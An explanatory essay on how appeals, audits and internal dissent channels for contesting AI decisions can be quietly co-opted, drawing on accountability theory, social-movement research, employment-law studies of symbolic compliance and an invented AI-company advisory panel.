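# Designing Channels for Contesting AI Decisions That Cannot Be Quietly Co-opted

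## Three ways to challenge an AI decision, and what it means for one to be co-opted

Public agencies and companies use artificial intelligence to make, or help make, decisions about people, such as how many hours of home care a disabled person gets, which job applicants a recruiter sees, whether an insurer pays for treatment, and which posts stay up on a social network. The companies that build the most capable AI systems also decide whether a new model is safe enough to release, which can affect people who never use it. Any of these decisions can be wrong. A *channel* is a standing arrangement through which someone can object to a decision or to the conduct of those responsible for it. The main channels for AI are appeals, audits and dissent channels, and an organization can keep all three running for years after they have stopped changing anything.

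### Appeals, audits and dissent channels

In an *appeal*, a person affected by a particular decision asks someone to review and change it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arkansas adopted an algorithm to set home-care hours for people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, and that nearly half of the recipients lost a substantial part of their care. A recipient who thinks their new hours are wrong can ask for a hearing. The *reviewing body* is the person, office, panel or tribunal that decides such a challenge.

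In an *audit*, someone other than the people who run a system examines it against stated criteria. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) discusses the example of an audit of pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants. The criterion was the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law under which a selection procedure is suspect if one group's pass rate is below four fifths of the highest group's pass rate. If 50 in 100 men pass, for instance, at least 40 in 100 women should pass.

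Hiring tools usually involve two organizations, the *developer* that builds the system and the *deployer* that uses it to make decisions, and each can blame the other. When job seekers sued the software company Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against them, Workday argued that it only supplied software to employers and made no hiring decisions. Pi and colleagues report that the court rejected this argument.

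A *dissent channel* is a route by which people inside an organization can object to its decisions. Suppose a researcher at an AI company believes her colleagues rushed the safety tests on a model due for release next week. She might write to a safety committee, use an internal reporting line or go to the board, if the company has opened those routes. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) draws on work that distinguishes whistleblowing through official routes from informal, improvised whistleblowing. Unlike a reporting line, an open letter is not a dissent channel, because no standing arrangement obliges anyone to answer it. But the prospect of an open letter may strongly influence whether anyone responds to concerns raised through the reporting line.

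### Accountability as a relation

All of these are attempts to hold somebody to account. Much of the writing on AI accountability takes its definition of the term from the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*, which can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a journalist or a boss. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may then face consequences.

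This definition of accountability is deliberately narrow. The actor must owe an explanation to a particular forum, so a press release does not count. Transparency alone does not count either, because no particular person or body may ever scrutinise what an organization publishes. Consultation does not count because, although it gives people a say before the decision, nobody has to justify anything to them afterwards, and a decision-maker who ignored them faces no consequences. The definition therefore excludes much of what is called accountability in AI, such as published model documentation, listening sessions and advisory panels, unless these come with a forum and some consequences.

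Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction, rather than its actual use, separates being answerable from handing over information with no commitment. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. Bovens prefers the softer word "consequences" because in many countries an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, cannot formally punish anyone but can still be very effective at getting redress. Parliament takes up the ombudsman's findings and presses the minister, who presses the head of the agency. A forum that relies on another body in this way can lose its force without any change to its own rules if that body stops paying attention.

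An appeal comes closest to supplying every step. The agency gives reasons for the cut, the recipient and the hearing officer can question those reasons, and the hearing officer decides. The decision also has consequences, which for Bovens include the power to block or amend a decision. But an appeal covers only one person's hours of care, and the formula that produced them may never come up.

Auditors are strong on information and judgement. They gather data, test the system and report whether it meets the criterion, and their work usually ends there. Kun compares a seven-stage description of AI audits by other researchers with the steps of accountability. In place of a sanction, the description has communication and advocacy, in which the auditors tell people what they found and somebody may act on it. It makes no explicit provision for a debate with the developer or for later changes to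 the system. Kun treats such changes as a separate step because the purpose of accountability is to improve future conduct.

The dissent channel differs from the other two. Our researcher hardly needs anyone to inform her, since she may have run some of the tests herself, but she lacks a forum. Accountability inside an organization normally runs downwards, with the superior as forum and the subordinate as actor, and a dissent channel has to reverse this. Often the people who hear her objection are the executives who made the decision, or people who report to them. The actor and the forum are then the same, and they decide whether there are any consequences.

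### Leverage

A channel can formally include every step and still not help the people who use it. *Leverage* is a challenger's ability to make the decision-maker act differently from how it would otherwise have acted. It is hard to observe because we can't see what the decision-maker would have done without the challenge. If an agency restores someone's care hours because a clerk had already spotted a typing error, the challenge didn't cause the change. An agency may also lose very few appeals because its managers fear the hearing officer and take care beforehand. Bovens points out that many actors anticipate a forum's negative verdict and adjust their policies in advance. A low *reversal rate* (the share of decided appeals in which the original decision changes) could therefore be a sign that a channel is ineffective or that it works fairly well.

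What the challenger can influence also matters. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) defines contestability as a property that lets affected people challenge and influence either the immediate outcome or future decision-making, so influence over one is enough. In the formal version, a system *A* meets the system-level condition if, for every stakeholder, there is some input *x* leading to a decision *d* = *A*(*x*), with an explanation, and some available challenge *c* that succeeds. A challenge succeeds if someone either corrects *d* or changes *A*.

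Read literally, this condition is weak. A benefits system would meet it if every claimant could win one appeal over a mistyped date of birth, even if the formula never changed. The overall score that Moreira and colleagues propose adds a term for the success rate of whichever stakeholder succeeds least often. That helps, but all of those successes could still be individual corrections. Relief for one person is worth having, but it differs from a *system-level remedy*, which changes the AI system or rule itself.

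### Co-optation and its neighbours

*Co-optation* means absorbing critics, or their procedures, in a way that removes the threat they pose to a decision-maker without conceding what they asked for. A company might hire its sharpest critic, or adopt the audit she campaigned for, but continue the practice she wanted the audit to stop. The idea goes back to the sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). According to *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), Selznick's book led scholars to study organizations as sites of political struggle.

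*Symbolic compliance*, which is closely related to co-optation, means adopting the visible structures that a law or demand calls for, with little effect on practice. Unlike co-optation, it doesn't require a critic to absorb. An employer complies symbolically if it opens an AI complaints desk because a statute requires one, but reads none of the complaints. If it also puts the union's most troublesome member in charge of the desk, it is probably co-opting that critic as well.

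Challenges can also fail for other reasons, most plainly when a company openly refuses them. When Air Canada faced complaints that its chatbot had given misleading answers, the airline responded that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The facial recognition company Clearview AI argued in court that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it, because it is based in New York; the court disagreed. Pi and colleagues record both cases. After an open refusal, challengers at least know they have been refused and can pursue their case elsewhere.

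Honest compromise is harder to tell from co-optation because both can look the same from outside, with critics getting, say, three of the ten things they asked for. It helps to ask whether the decision-maker gave up anything it would have preferred to keep, and whether the critics can still press for the rest. In Arkansas, officials made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting changes to the algorithm, a tactic that Pi and colleagues classify as strategic concession. The exceptions were a real gain for those plaintiffs. But if they had also ended the litigation, the state would have stopped the people best placed to challenge the formula by giving them a few hours of care. Instead, the state eventually abandoned the algorithm after lawsuits and public outcry.

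A channel can also fail through incompetence. A hearing office with four staff and nine thousand files will lose some of them, which harms claimants even if nobody intended it. Political scientists have met this problem in studying regulatory capture, the bending of regulation towards the industry it is supposed to restrain. Most people who allege capture never establish what caused it, so Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* Under their definition, regulation is captured only if it strays from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, and does so "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

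Proof of intent is probably too much to require before calling a channel co-opted. Few managers write down such intentions, and an office may be short of money because someone wanted it to be. The pattern of errors is better evidence. Incompetent staff should make mistakes both for and against the decision-maker, and a decision-maker who finds those mistakes embarrassing will usually accept help with them. If nearly all the mistakes favour the decision-maker and continue after people have pointed them out, incompetence is no longer a good explanation.

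A channel can be co-opted to different degrees. Moss and Carpenter call capture weak when special interests make regulation less useful to the public than it could be, but still of some use, and strong when the regulation does harm on balance. They suspect that strong capture is far less common, and the same may well be true of channels. An appeals office that can correct only arithmetic has lost most of its value, but it can still help a claimant whose decision contains an arithmetic error. The office does harm when people use its existence to argue against anything better. The Arkansas agency tried roughly this when it argued that the plaintiffs had to exhaust its administrative remedies before going to court. The state's Supreme Court rejected the argument.

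### Why the loss can be quiet

A minister who abolishes an appeals office can expect protest, but there may be none if the minister keeps the office open and removes its power to change decisions. Outsiders still see the same office, the same form and an annual report that counts cases received and closed. The staff may be as conscientious as ever. Each claimant sees only one case, and a refusal letter reads much the same whether or not the hearing could have changed the decision.

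Often the change that matters is made earlier and outside the channel. Google employees protested against Project Maven, an AI contract with the US military, and the company gave up the work. Employees later protested against Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government, without success. Pi and colleagues attribute this to the contract's terms, which prevent Google from withdrawing its services. These were open protests, but a formal channel would also have failed, because staff could still object but management had signed away its power to act on their objections.

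Magna Carta lost its means of enforcement in a similar way. Kun uses Clause 61 of the 1215 charter as an early example of accountability. Under it, the barons were to elect twenty-five of their number to guard the liberties the king had granted. Any four of the twenty-five could demand redress from him, backed by armed force. When the next king's regents reissued the charter in 1216, they left the clause out, and the charter became famous without it.

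### Six points at which a channel can fail

The earliest failure is a lack of *access*. People cannot challenge a decision they have never heard about or have no standing to dispute, and many will not try if they need a lawyer to fill in the form.

A challenge that is admitted can still fail at *review*. The hearing officer may see the algorithm's score but nothing that went into it, have only a few minutes for each file, or lack the power to replace the original decision.

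A *system-level remedy* goes further by correcting the system for everyone it affects. Without one, a thousand claimants can win appeals against the same faulty formula and leave it in use for everyone who did not appeal. Even a court order may not get a formula replaced. In Idaho, people whose Medicaid budgets the state had cut using a formula won a court-mandated replacement in 2017, but the state had still not fully put it in place when Pi and colleagues wrote about the case.

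A challenge passes through access, review and system-level remedy, but a channel also depends on conditions outside these stages, above all *information*. Idaho at first claimed that its budget formula was a trade secret, so the plaintiffs had to dispute a number without seeing how the state had calculated it. Auditors are even more vulnerable to having information withheld, because the developer usually holds the data and decides what to share.

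*Control of the reviewing body* depends on who appoints its members, who pays for it and who can close it down. The barons of 1215 understood this and chose the twenty-five themselves. Dissent channels are the most vulnerable here because the company whose decision is in dispute normally sets up the committee, picks its members and employs the person complaining.

The remaining point is *outside support*, meaning the lawyers, unions, journalists, regulators and courts who can impose consequences for ignoring a finding. An ombudsman can get an agency to act if parliament is attentive. Auditors need a regulator, a customer or a newspaper to act on their report, and managers can more easily dismiss a researcher's objection to a release if they are sure that nobody outside the organization will take it up.

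## How organizations absorb critics and movements lose force

Most channels for contesting AI decisions are too new to have a history of decline. But sociologists have studied how older organizations absorb their critics since the 1940s, and have also studied how protest movements turn into offices with paid staff. The second process is called *institutionalization*, in which a movement or demand becomes a permanent organization, office or routine. It can happen without co-optation, but the two often occur together, and the people involved can find it hard to tell which is happening.

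### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Selznick developed the idea of co-optation by studying the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that Congress set up in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the American South. The agency had powerful enemies from the start, including private electricity companies that fought it in court. Its directors promised to govern from the "grass roots", working through institutions already in the valley instead of giving orders from Washington.

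Selznick originally defined co-optation as the absorption of new people into an organization's leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz 1964, *Philip Selznick*). This definition leaves open whether the newcomers get any power, so Selznick distinguished formal co-optation, in which an organization shares the appearance or burdens of authority, from informal co-optation, in which it shares power itself. Organizations tend to use the formal kind when they need public legitimacy or help with the work. They use the informal kind when an outside group is strong enough to hurt them, and they usually keep quiet about it because admitting it would undermine their claim to serve everyone.

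The TVA did both. Farmers joined local associations that handled its fertilizer, and by 1949 such associations served all but 10 of the valley's 125 counties. The members did some of the work and made the programme look local, but they did not set farm policy. The TVA had handed much of that policy to the state agricultural colleges and their advisers, who had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most say. In return, the agency gained the support of people who might otherwise have sided with its enemies. But the colleges' allies inside the TVA worked against other federal programmes, including one for poor tenant farmers, and got the agency to cut back the public land it had meant to keep around its reservoirs.

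People today usually use "co-optation" to mean cases like the farmers' associations. The deal with the colleges is closer to regulatory capture, because the outsiders changed the agency. Both can happen at once, and the more visible one may distract from the other. For example, a company that sells tenant-screening software might put renters' advocates on a public committee while its largest landlord customers decide privately what the software does.

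*Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the TVA's early history, gives more weight than Selznick did to New Deal conflicts, policy networks and "ruthless domination". According to Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance*, David Lilienthal, one of the agency's directors, portrayed its self-serving compromises as visionary ideals.

### How often recognition brings nothing else

William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) gives a rough idea of how common co-optation is. Gamson randomly sampled 53 "challenging groups" from the hundreds active in the United States between 1800 and 1945, including the National Urban League and the Tobacco Night Riders. He recorded two outcomes for each group, which Giugni (1994) describes in *The outcomes of social movements*. *Acceptance* means the group's opponents came to treat it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests. *New advantages*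 means the people it spoke for gained something during the challenge or its aftermath. Since a group could achieve both outcomes, either one alone, or neither, there are four possible results.

| | Won new advantages | Won no new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| **Not accepted** | Preemption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

The counts follow from published percentages. Tilly's *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978) reports that 80% of the accepted groups won new advantages, against 21% of the rest. *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, reports that 58% of all the groups won acceptance, new advantages or both. With 53 groups, these four counts are the only whole numbers that match all three percentages.

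Co-optation in this sense means that the opponent accepts a group but gives it no new advantages, and it is the rarest of the four outcomes. Of the 25 groups that won recognition, 20 also won something for their people. On these figures, an activist has no reason to assume that an invitation to talk is a trap. In preemption, the reverse case, the opponent grants benefits but still refuses to deal with the group.

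The table supports only cautious conclusions. Five cases are too few to show what co-opted groups have in common. Strong groups may have won both recognition and benefits because they were strong, in which case recognition did not produce the benefits. Giugni also reports the objection that the groups' outcomes were not independent, since one group's success may have depended on another's. The table probably overstates how much opponents conceded, because a group that won one demand out of ten, accepted a seat on a committee and never challenged its opponents again would count as a full response.

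### How courts absorbed community mediation

Gamson's table records where groups ended up, but co-optation usually takes years. *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005) traces the process through the American community mediation movement. Mediators help people settle a dispute themselves, without a judge imposing a settlement. The movement arose in the late 1970s because its founders thought the courts were expensive, slow and unresponsive to community needs. They also wanted local people to control how their neighbourhoods handled conflict, and they valued volunteering and social justice. Over the next 25 years, the courts absorbed much of the movement into their own work.

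Coy and Hedeen divide co-optation into four stages, roughly engagement, appropriation, assimilation and regulation, each with several steps.

Engagement begins when each side can benefit from the other without giving anything up. A new mediation centre needs disputes to mediate, and a busy court has plenty. If a judge starts referring quarrels about fences and barking dogs to the centre, its volunteers get experience, the neighbours get a quicker hearing and the court has a smaller caseload.

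In appropriation, an established institution takes over a movement's language and techniques. A court might open a mediation programme in the courthouse to clear cases, with sessions that have the same name as the volunteers' sessions and look much like them. But local control is gone, and the movement finds it harder to explain what it wants that the court isn't already providing. Employers can similarly use grievance procedures to adopt the form of a demand.

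Assimilation brings in the movement's people and programmes. A community dispute centre that gets most of its cases from the court comes to depend on it, and more so if the court system also funds the centre, as New York's has done since the early 1980s. Funders want to know how many cases a centre closed. That number doesn't include training residents to settle conflicts without official help, so a director with a small budget will be tempted to drop the training.

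Under regulation, courts or legislatures decide who may mediate and what training they need. A rule meant to protect the public can also shut out the neighbours for whom the movement created the role. Mediators can then accept the rules, fight them or start again outside the regulated system.

Each step is easy to defend when someone takes it. A centre that refused court referrals on principle would help fewer people, and its volunteers might reasonably question the principle. A stage model is useful because it directs attention to the whole sequence, while an activist making one decision sees only the next step. But Coy and Hedeen based the model on a single movement whose outcome they already knew, so each step may look more decisive than it was. Other movements can stop at appropriation or turn back. Coy and Hedeen suggest only that scholars may find the model useful "in whole or in part"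 elsewhere.

Murphree, Wright and Ebaugh (1996) studied residents' opposition to a proposed toxic waste site and described three tactics that the more powerful side uses against opponents. *Channeling* steers opposition into a setting that the developer can manage. *Inclusion* gives opponents a role in the process. *Salience control* shifts which issues seem important, for instance by getting people to discuss the lorry routes instead of whether to build the site. American towns used channeling when they introduced permits for marches after the protests of the 1960s. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* explains that this gave protesters a legal way to protest but took away much of their ability to disrupt.

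The tactics failed in the toxic waste case, as the study's title indicates. Opponents can notice when they are being co-opted. Trumpy's *Subject to Negotiation* (2008) examines corporations and treats both co-optation and reform as outcomes of bargaining between a company and its critics.

### How success weakens a movement

A movement can also lose force without anyone trying to tame it. The classic argument is Robert Michels's *Political Parties* (1911), which drew on the German Social Democrats, a mass-membership socialist party. Thousands of members cannot run a party together, so they delegate the work to officials, who become experts and control the party's newspapers and funds. Most members have jobs and little time to check on the officials. Eventually the officials have salaries and positions to protect, so they avoid risks that might bring the police or empty the treasury. Michels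 called this the iron law of oligarchy, meaning that every large organization comes to be ruled by a few people, even if it exists to oppose such rule.

In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward applied a sharper version of this argument to protest by the unemployed and by industrial workers in the 1930s, the civil rights movement and the welfare rights movement. They argued that poor people have little money and few votes that anyone needs, but can disrupt institutions that depend on their cooperation by striking, refusing to pay rent or breaking the rules. In their account, concessions come while the disruption lasts.

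At that point, Piven and Cloward argue, leaders mistakenly believe that lasting gains require a lasting organization, so they turn from causing trouble to recruiting members. Recruiting takes time, as well as money that the poor do not have. The leaders seek that money from elites, who will provide it only if the organization helps calm the unrest. As a result, the organization grows while the threat of disruption declines. Piven and Cloward also argued that governments tend to withdraw welfare concessions once turmoil subsides. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) recounts that this claim prompted a long series of studies, which did not produce a clear answer.

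The claim about money has some support. In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), Jenkins and Eckert traced foundation grants to American civil rights organizations and found that patrons mostly reacted to protest that was already under way, and that their money favoured moderate and professional organizations. In the 1950s, white officials in the deep South treated the NAACP, the oldest of the large civil rights groups, as intolerably radical. Younger groups took the risk of holding sit-ins in the early 1960s, which made the NAACP look moderate by comparison and helped increase its contributions tenfold over the next several years.

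Suzanne Staggenborg's 1988 study of the American pro-choice movement found that formal organizations with professional leaders leaned towards conventional tactics such as lobbying and seldom started disruptive ones. The reasons may be practical rather than a matter of timidity, since staff can lobby full time from an office and funders can see what they are paying for.

Success also divides movements. Meyer and Laschever (2014), in *Social Movements and the Institutionalization of Dissent in America*, describe how American politics brings in activists who can work on gradual change and marginalizes the rest. Activists take government posts, parties adopt and often redefine their ideas, legislatures pass laws, new agencies take up the cause, and the movement's groups become professional lobbies. These real gains also split the coalition, because moderates now have a stake to protect and radicals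 no longer have respectable allies. Meyer and Laschever think entry can give activists critical leverage, but only if they accept the basic structure of power and scale back their ambitions.

### The case for getting organized

Gamson's data seem to contradict Piven and Cloward. The successful groups he studied tended to be bureaucratic and centralized, with a written constitution, a membership list and several levels of organization. The 43% of groups that split did worse than the others. Giugni's later review reports that most reanalyses at least partly confirmed the main findings.

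However, when Mirowsky and Ross (1981) reanalyzed Gamson's data with better statistical methods, they found that bureaucracy and centralization helped groups win acceptance but not new advantages. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* suggests that they help with acceptance because an opponent needs an identifiable leader to talk to. Gamson's data link new advantages to what he called constraints, meaning actions that put the opponent at a disadvantage, such as strikes and boycotts. Nonviolent constraints had the stronger association with success.

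If organization earns recognition and disruption earns concessions, both sides of the dispute are partly right. A group that keeps its organization but loses its ability to disrupt is then heading for co-optation, which in Gamson's table means recognition without concessions. That premise is disputed, however. Jack Goldstone's reanalysis (1980) found that neither organization nor tactics had any effect. In his account, groups won when a national crisis weakened their opponents.

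Organizations also usually outlast protests. Staggenborg found that formal pro-choice groups were more stable than informal ones and better able to exploit changes in the political environment. That stability matters a lot against a permanent opponent. A company can wait out a picket more easily than it can wait out a group that still has a lawyer and records five years later. Jenkins and Eckert likewise saw professional organizations as useful for preserving what protest had won.

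The evidence closest to Piven and Cloward's subject is Cress and Snow's study (2000) of 15 organizations that campaigned for homeless people. The five that succeeded had all survived for at least a year, held regular meetings and run campaigns, so some organization seems to have been necessary even for the very poor. Disruption worked for groups with allies on the city council. In cities that already had a record of responding to homelessness, groups could succeed without disruption.

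Not all organizations develop into the oligarchies Michels predicted. *Social Movements* (McAdam, McCarthy and Zald) credits a 1966 article by Zald and Ash with undermining the view that oligarchy is inevitable, by showing that movement organizations can develop in different ways. Marshall Ganz's work on the United Farm Workers, a union of mostly Mexican-American farm labourers, suggests some of the conditions for avoiding it. Leaders made better strategic decisions when they had to answer to members in regular, open meetings whose decisions people then carried out, and when at least part of the money came from members. Co-optation is also only one of the ways a movement can end. *Four Stages of Social Movements* (Christiansen, 2024) also lists repression, failure, success and absorption into the mainstream.

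### Telling co-optation from influence

Some scholars would rather drop the concept of co-optation, because calling activists co-opted implies that they sold out, and an outsider who says so may know little about the choices they had. In *The inner struggle*, Guevara Fino (2025) reports this objection and responds that activists themselves experience co-optation in moral terms, asking whether they are still acting like the kind of person they aspire to be. Guevara Fino calls this moral authenticity and would keep it in the analysis.

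Markus Holdo's *Reasons of Power* (2016) questions critics' frequent assumption that officials who invite people in will co-opt them if they can. Holdo studied participatory budgeting in Rosario, Argentina, where residents help decide how the city spends part of its money. He argued that officials had reason to leave the participants independent, because the process gave the city legitimacy only as long as people believed the participants spoke for themselves. I find this persuasive for a city with elections, but it depends on an audience that can tell whether participants are independent. A company gains much the same credit from a compliant panel if nobody outside can see how compliant it is.

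Both objections are easier to meet if the test for co-optation ignores motives and sincerity. The test can use a stricter version of the two questions that identify an honest compromise. First, did the critics get a change that they had asked for and would not otherwise have got? Second, can they still penalize the decision-maker for ignoring them? Critics who got such a change had influence. Critics were co-opted if being absorbed took away their power to penalize the decision-maker and they got no such change in return. If they got the change but gave up that power, they made a trade, which may be good or bad depending on how easily the decision-maker can reverse the change. If they got no change but kept their power, the dispute is still open.

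Critics' success has to be measured against demands they listed before they were invited in. Otherwise their aims may shrink to match what they are offered, and everyone will agree that they got what they wanted. Benefits to the critics' own organization, such as a seat, a grant or a meeting with the chief executive, should not count as success. *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* warns that movements which concentrate on organizational gains can fail to produce any public benefit.

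It is hard to tell whether critics changed a decision, because it might have changed without them. In 1995 Shell dropped its plan to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, in the sea after Greenpeace called a boycott and sales fell. Giugni points out that even here, where influence seems about as clear as it gets, some third party might have caused the reversal. Decision-makers' own accounts may be biased. When Melvin Small interviewed former US officials about the protests against the Vietnam War, he knew they would be reluctant to admit to being swayed, so he asked only what about the movement had caught their attention. A company that set up an advisory panel to look responsive probably has the opposite bias, because it has reason to exaggerate the panel's influence. Better evidence would be a draft decision that changed after the panel objected, especially if the change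 cost money or delayed a launch.

### An invented advisory panel

Suppose an AI company releases a powerful model two weeks before outside researchers finish testing it for dangerous abilities. Two hundred people picket its offices. They want the company to let outside tests finish before any future release, and to publish the results.

Suppose protesters are picketing an AI company, and the company invites their three best-known organizers to join a nine-member advisory panel. A vice-president wants the pickets gone before a large customer signs a contract, and the organizers want to see test results that they could never get by picketing. This is engagement, and the organizers have good reason to accept. The company then announces a policy of "independent testing", in which testers it has chosen get five days with each model and report to the company in private. The phrase came from the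 protesters' leaflets, so people who hear it now assume that the protesters won.

A company takes about a year to assimilate the campaign organizers who join its panel. Panel members receive a fee and sign confidentiality agreements, so they can't comment when journalists call. The company's staff draw up an agenda full of worthwhile topics, such as how the model talks to children, but the panel never gets to release dates. The organizers spend their evenings reading drafts. The campaigners who distrusted the panel keep picketing, but only twenty of them are left.

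Then the company gives the panel a charter. The panel may advise on matters the company refers to it, and its members may not campaign against the company during their terms. When the next model is ready, the company moves the launch forward, again before the tests are complete. The panel finds out from the press release. One organizer writes an objection, which under the charter goes to the vice-president who chose the date. The organizer thinks about resigning, but she would lose her only view of the test results, and she isn't sure anyone would come to a protest if she called one, so she stays and says nothing in public.

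The company adopted 26 of the 31 recommendations counted in the panel's annual report, and some of them may have made the model safer for children. But neither of the two original demands has made progress, and the people who made them can no longer draw a large protest, so this is co-optation by the test. Nobody at the company had to plan it, and the vice-president may sincerely believe that the panel is a success.

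The verdict would be different if the company had held the model back for six weeks because the panel insisted that the outside tests finish first. The panel would then have had influence, even with the fees and the confidentiality agreements. The verdict would also change if two of the three organizers had stayed off the panel and kept the campaign's membership together, and the third had struck out the clause against campaigning before she signed. The company would still have released the model early, but two hundred people might have been outside again the next morning.

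## How complaint procedures become symbols of compliance

Symbolic compliance can occur even when there are no critics to co-opt. The best evidence on it comes from American workplaces, where employers set up internal complaint procedures in the decades after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination. Sociologists have studied these procedures in personnel offices and in court, and have measured some of their effects.

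### Structures that reassure outsiders

In "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many of their departments, job titles and written procedures because outsiders expect a properly run organization to have them, not because they help to coordinate the work, as was usually assumed. A firm without a safety officer, for example, looks negligent to its insurer and to a court, even if safety officers in that industry make no difference to the accident rate. Meyer and Rowan called such beliefs about how to run an organization "myths" because people accept them without checking.

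A structure that exists to reassure outsiders can get in the way of the work. Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations cope by keeping the two apart, or *decoupling* them. The structure stays in place, the staff do the job as they think best, and everyone avoids looking too closely at the gap.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an employer prints a complaint procedure in the staff handbook, but nobody answers the complaints. In means-ends decoupling, staff follow the procedure by logging each complaint, interviewing both sides and writing a decision within thirty days, but discrimination remains as common as before. Bromley and Powell thought means-ends decoupling was becoming more common because outsiders increasingly check whether organizations follow their own policies.

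An inspector who reads the complaints log will catch an employer that ignores complaints, but may give a top rating to one whose careful procedure achieves nothing. AI law could easily have the same problem. If a statute entitles people to have a human reconsider an automated refusal of benefits, an agency could give every claimant that review, on time and with a signed letter, while the reviewers approve whatever the system recommended.

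### From a vague law to a procedure

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar, argued that organizations subject to a law help shape what it comes to mean, and that courts then adopt the organizations' version. Edelman called this *legal endogeneity*, where "endogenous" means arising inside the system it affects.

The process starts with a vague law. The Civil Rights Act largely left employers to work out what to do about discrimination day to day. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) point out in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* that none of the federal equal-employment statutes explicitly requires any particular office or procedure.

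Personnel managers and employment lawyers filled the gap by recommending grievance procedures that resembled a small court, with a written complaint, an investigation and a decision. They told employers that these procedures would settle disputes before anyone sued. The advice was plausible, and it also gave personnel departments more to do.

Employers took the advice and then copied one another, because a firm without a procedure looked careless once most of its competitors had one. Dobbin and Kalev report in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (2019) that 95% of companies had a grievance procedure for sexual harassment by 1998.

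Employers' lawyers then cited the procedures in court as evidence that their clients treated people fairly, and judges were receptive. According to Krieger and colleagues, most federal judges had held leadership roles in organizations and represented large ones as lawyers, so a formal procedure would have looked to them like ordinary good management.

Finally, the procedure became part of the law. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, both decided in 1998, the Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some claims of harassment by a supervisor. The defence applies if the employer took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the worker unreasonably failed to use the employer's procedures. Judges could read "reasonable care" as requiring a procedure that works. If they accept any procedure, a ban on discrimination becomes, in practice,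 a duty to have a procedure, which the employer's own advisers have designed.

Complaint procedures can become symbols of compliance even if nobody involved is cynical. Dobbin and Kalev (2020) recall that grievance procedures had seemed like good news for both employees and companies.

### Two tests of the theory

Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger tested the theory on grievance procedures in "The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation" (1999). They combined articles from personnel journals, federal court decisions, and a survey of several hundred employers that recorded when each had set up a procedure. The timing fitted the theory. Writers in the journals promoted grievance procedures as protection against lawsuits before the courts had given them much reason to. Employers adopted the procedures, and courts later began to give them weight. The advice began as little more than a professional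 belief and became sound partly because so many employers followed it.

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) measured how often judges accepted a procedure without examining it, which the order of events doesn't show. The study covered federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and sampled every fiftieth one from a legal database, 1,024 in all. Law students with at least 100 hours of training in the coding scheme checked each opinion for 45 kinds of organizational structure, from anti-harassment policies to employee handbooks. A judge *deferred* to a structure if the opinion used it as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, without seriously asking whether it worked.

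Krieger and colleagues give some startling examples. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeals court overturned a finding of race discrimination, noting that the worker had never used the hospital's grievance procedure. The personnel director had told him it would be "useless". In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the company's policy required a woman to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and didn't guarantee protection from retaliation for people who complained. The judge recognized that the policy was flawed but ruled for the employer because "any reasonable policy will do".

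Judicial deference grew as the procedures spread. In the federal trial courts, it appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions during the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when the worker lacked clout and when the case depended on something nobody could observe, such as the employer's intent. Judges have to infer intent from indirect signs, and an orderly procedure is one they can easily find.

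Krieger and colleagues found that workers won at least part of their case in 43% of the same opinions. With other features of the case held constant, each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it cut the worker's odds of winning to about a third of what they were, so a worker with an even chance would drop to roughly one in four. A structure that the judge had examined and found adequate cut the odds only slightly more. Judges also deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved. On these figures, an employer thinking only of lawsuits had little reason to pay for a procedure that worked.

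A judge might instead decide for the employer on other grounds and mention the procedure afterwards to make the opinion look better. Krieger and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this fully explains the association. It was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour workers, and it held when the researchers compared opinions by the same judge. It also held in cases where the employer had asked to win without a trial. Judges deciding such requests may not draw inferences against the worker, so they shouldn't have counted the procedure in the employer's favour.

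These checks account for differences between judges better than for differences between cases. A worker with weak evidence is likely to lose and also gives the judge little reason to examine the employer's policies closely. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the mechanism has some experimental support. Krieger and colleagues cite work by Kaiser and others (2013), in which white people and men read descriptions of fictional companies. They saw a company as fairer to minorities and women if it had diversity structures, even when the description included evidence that the company had disadvantaged those groups.

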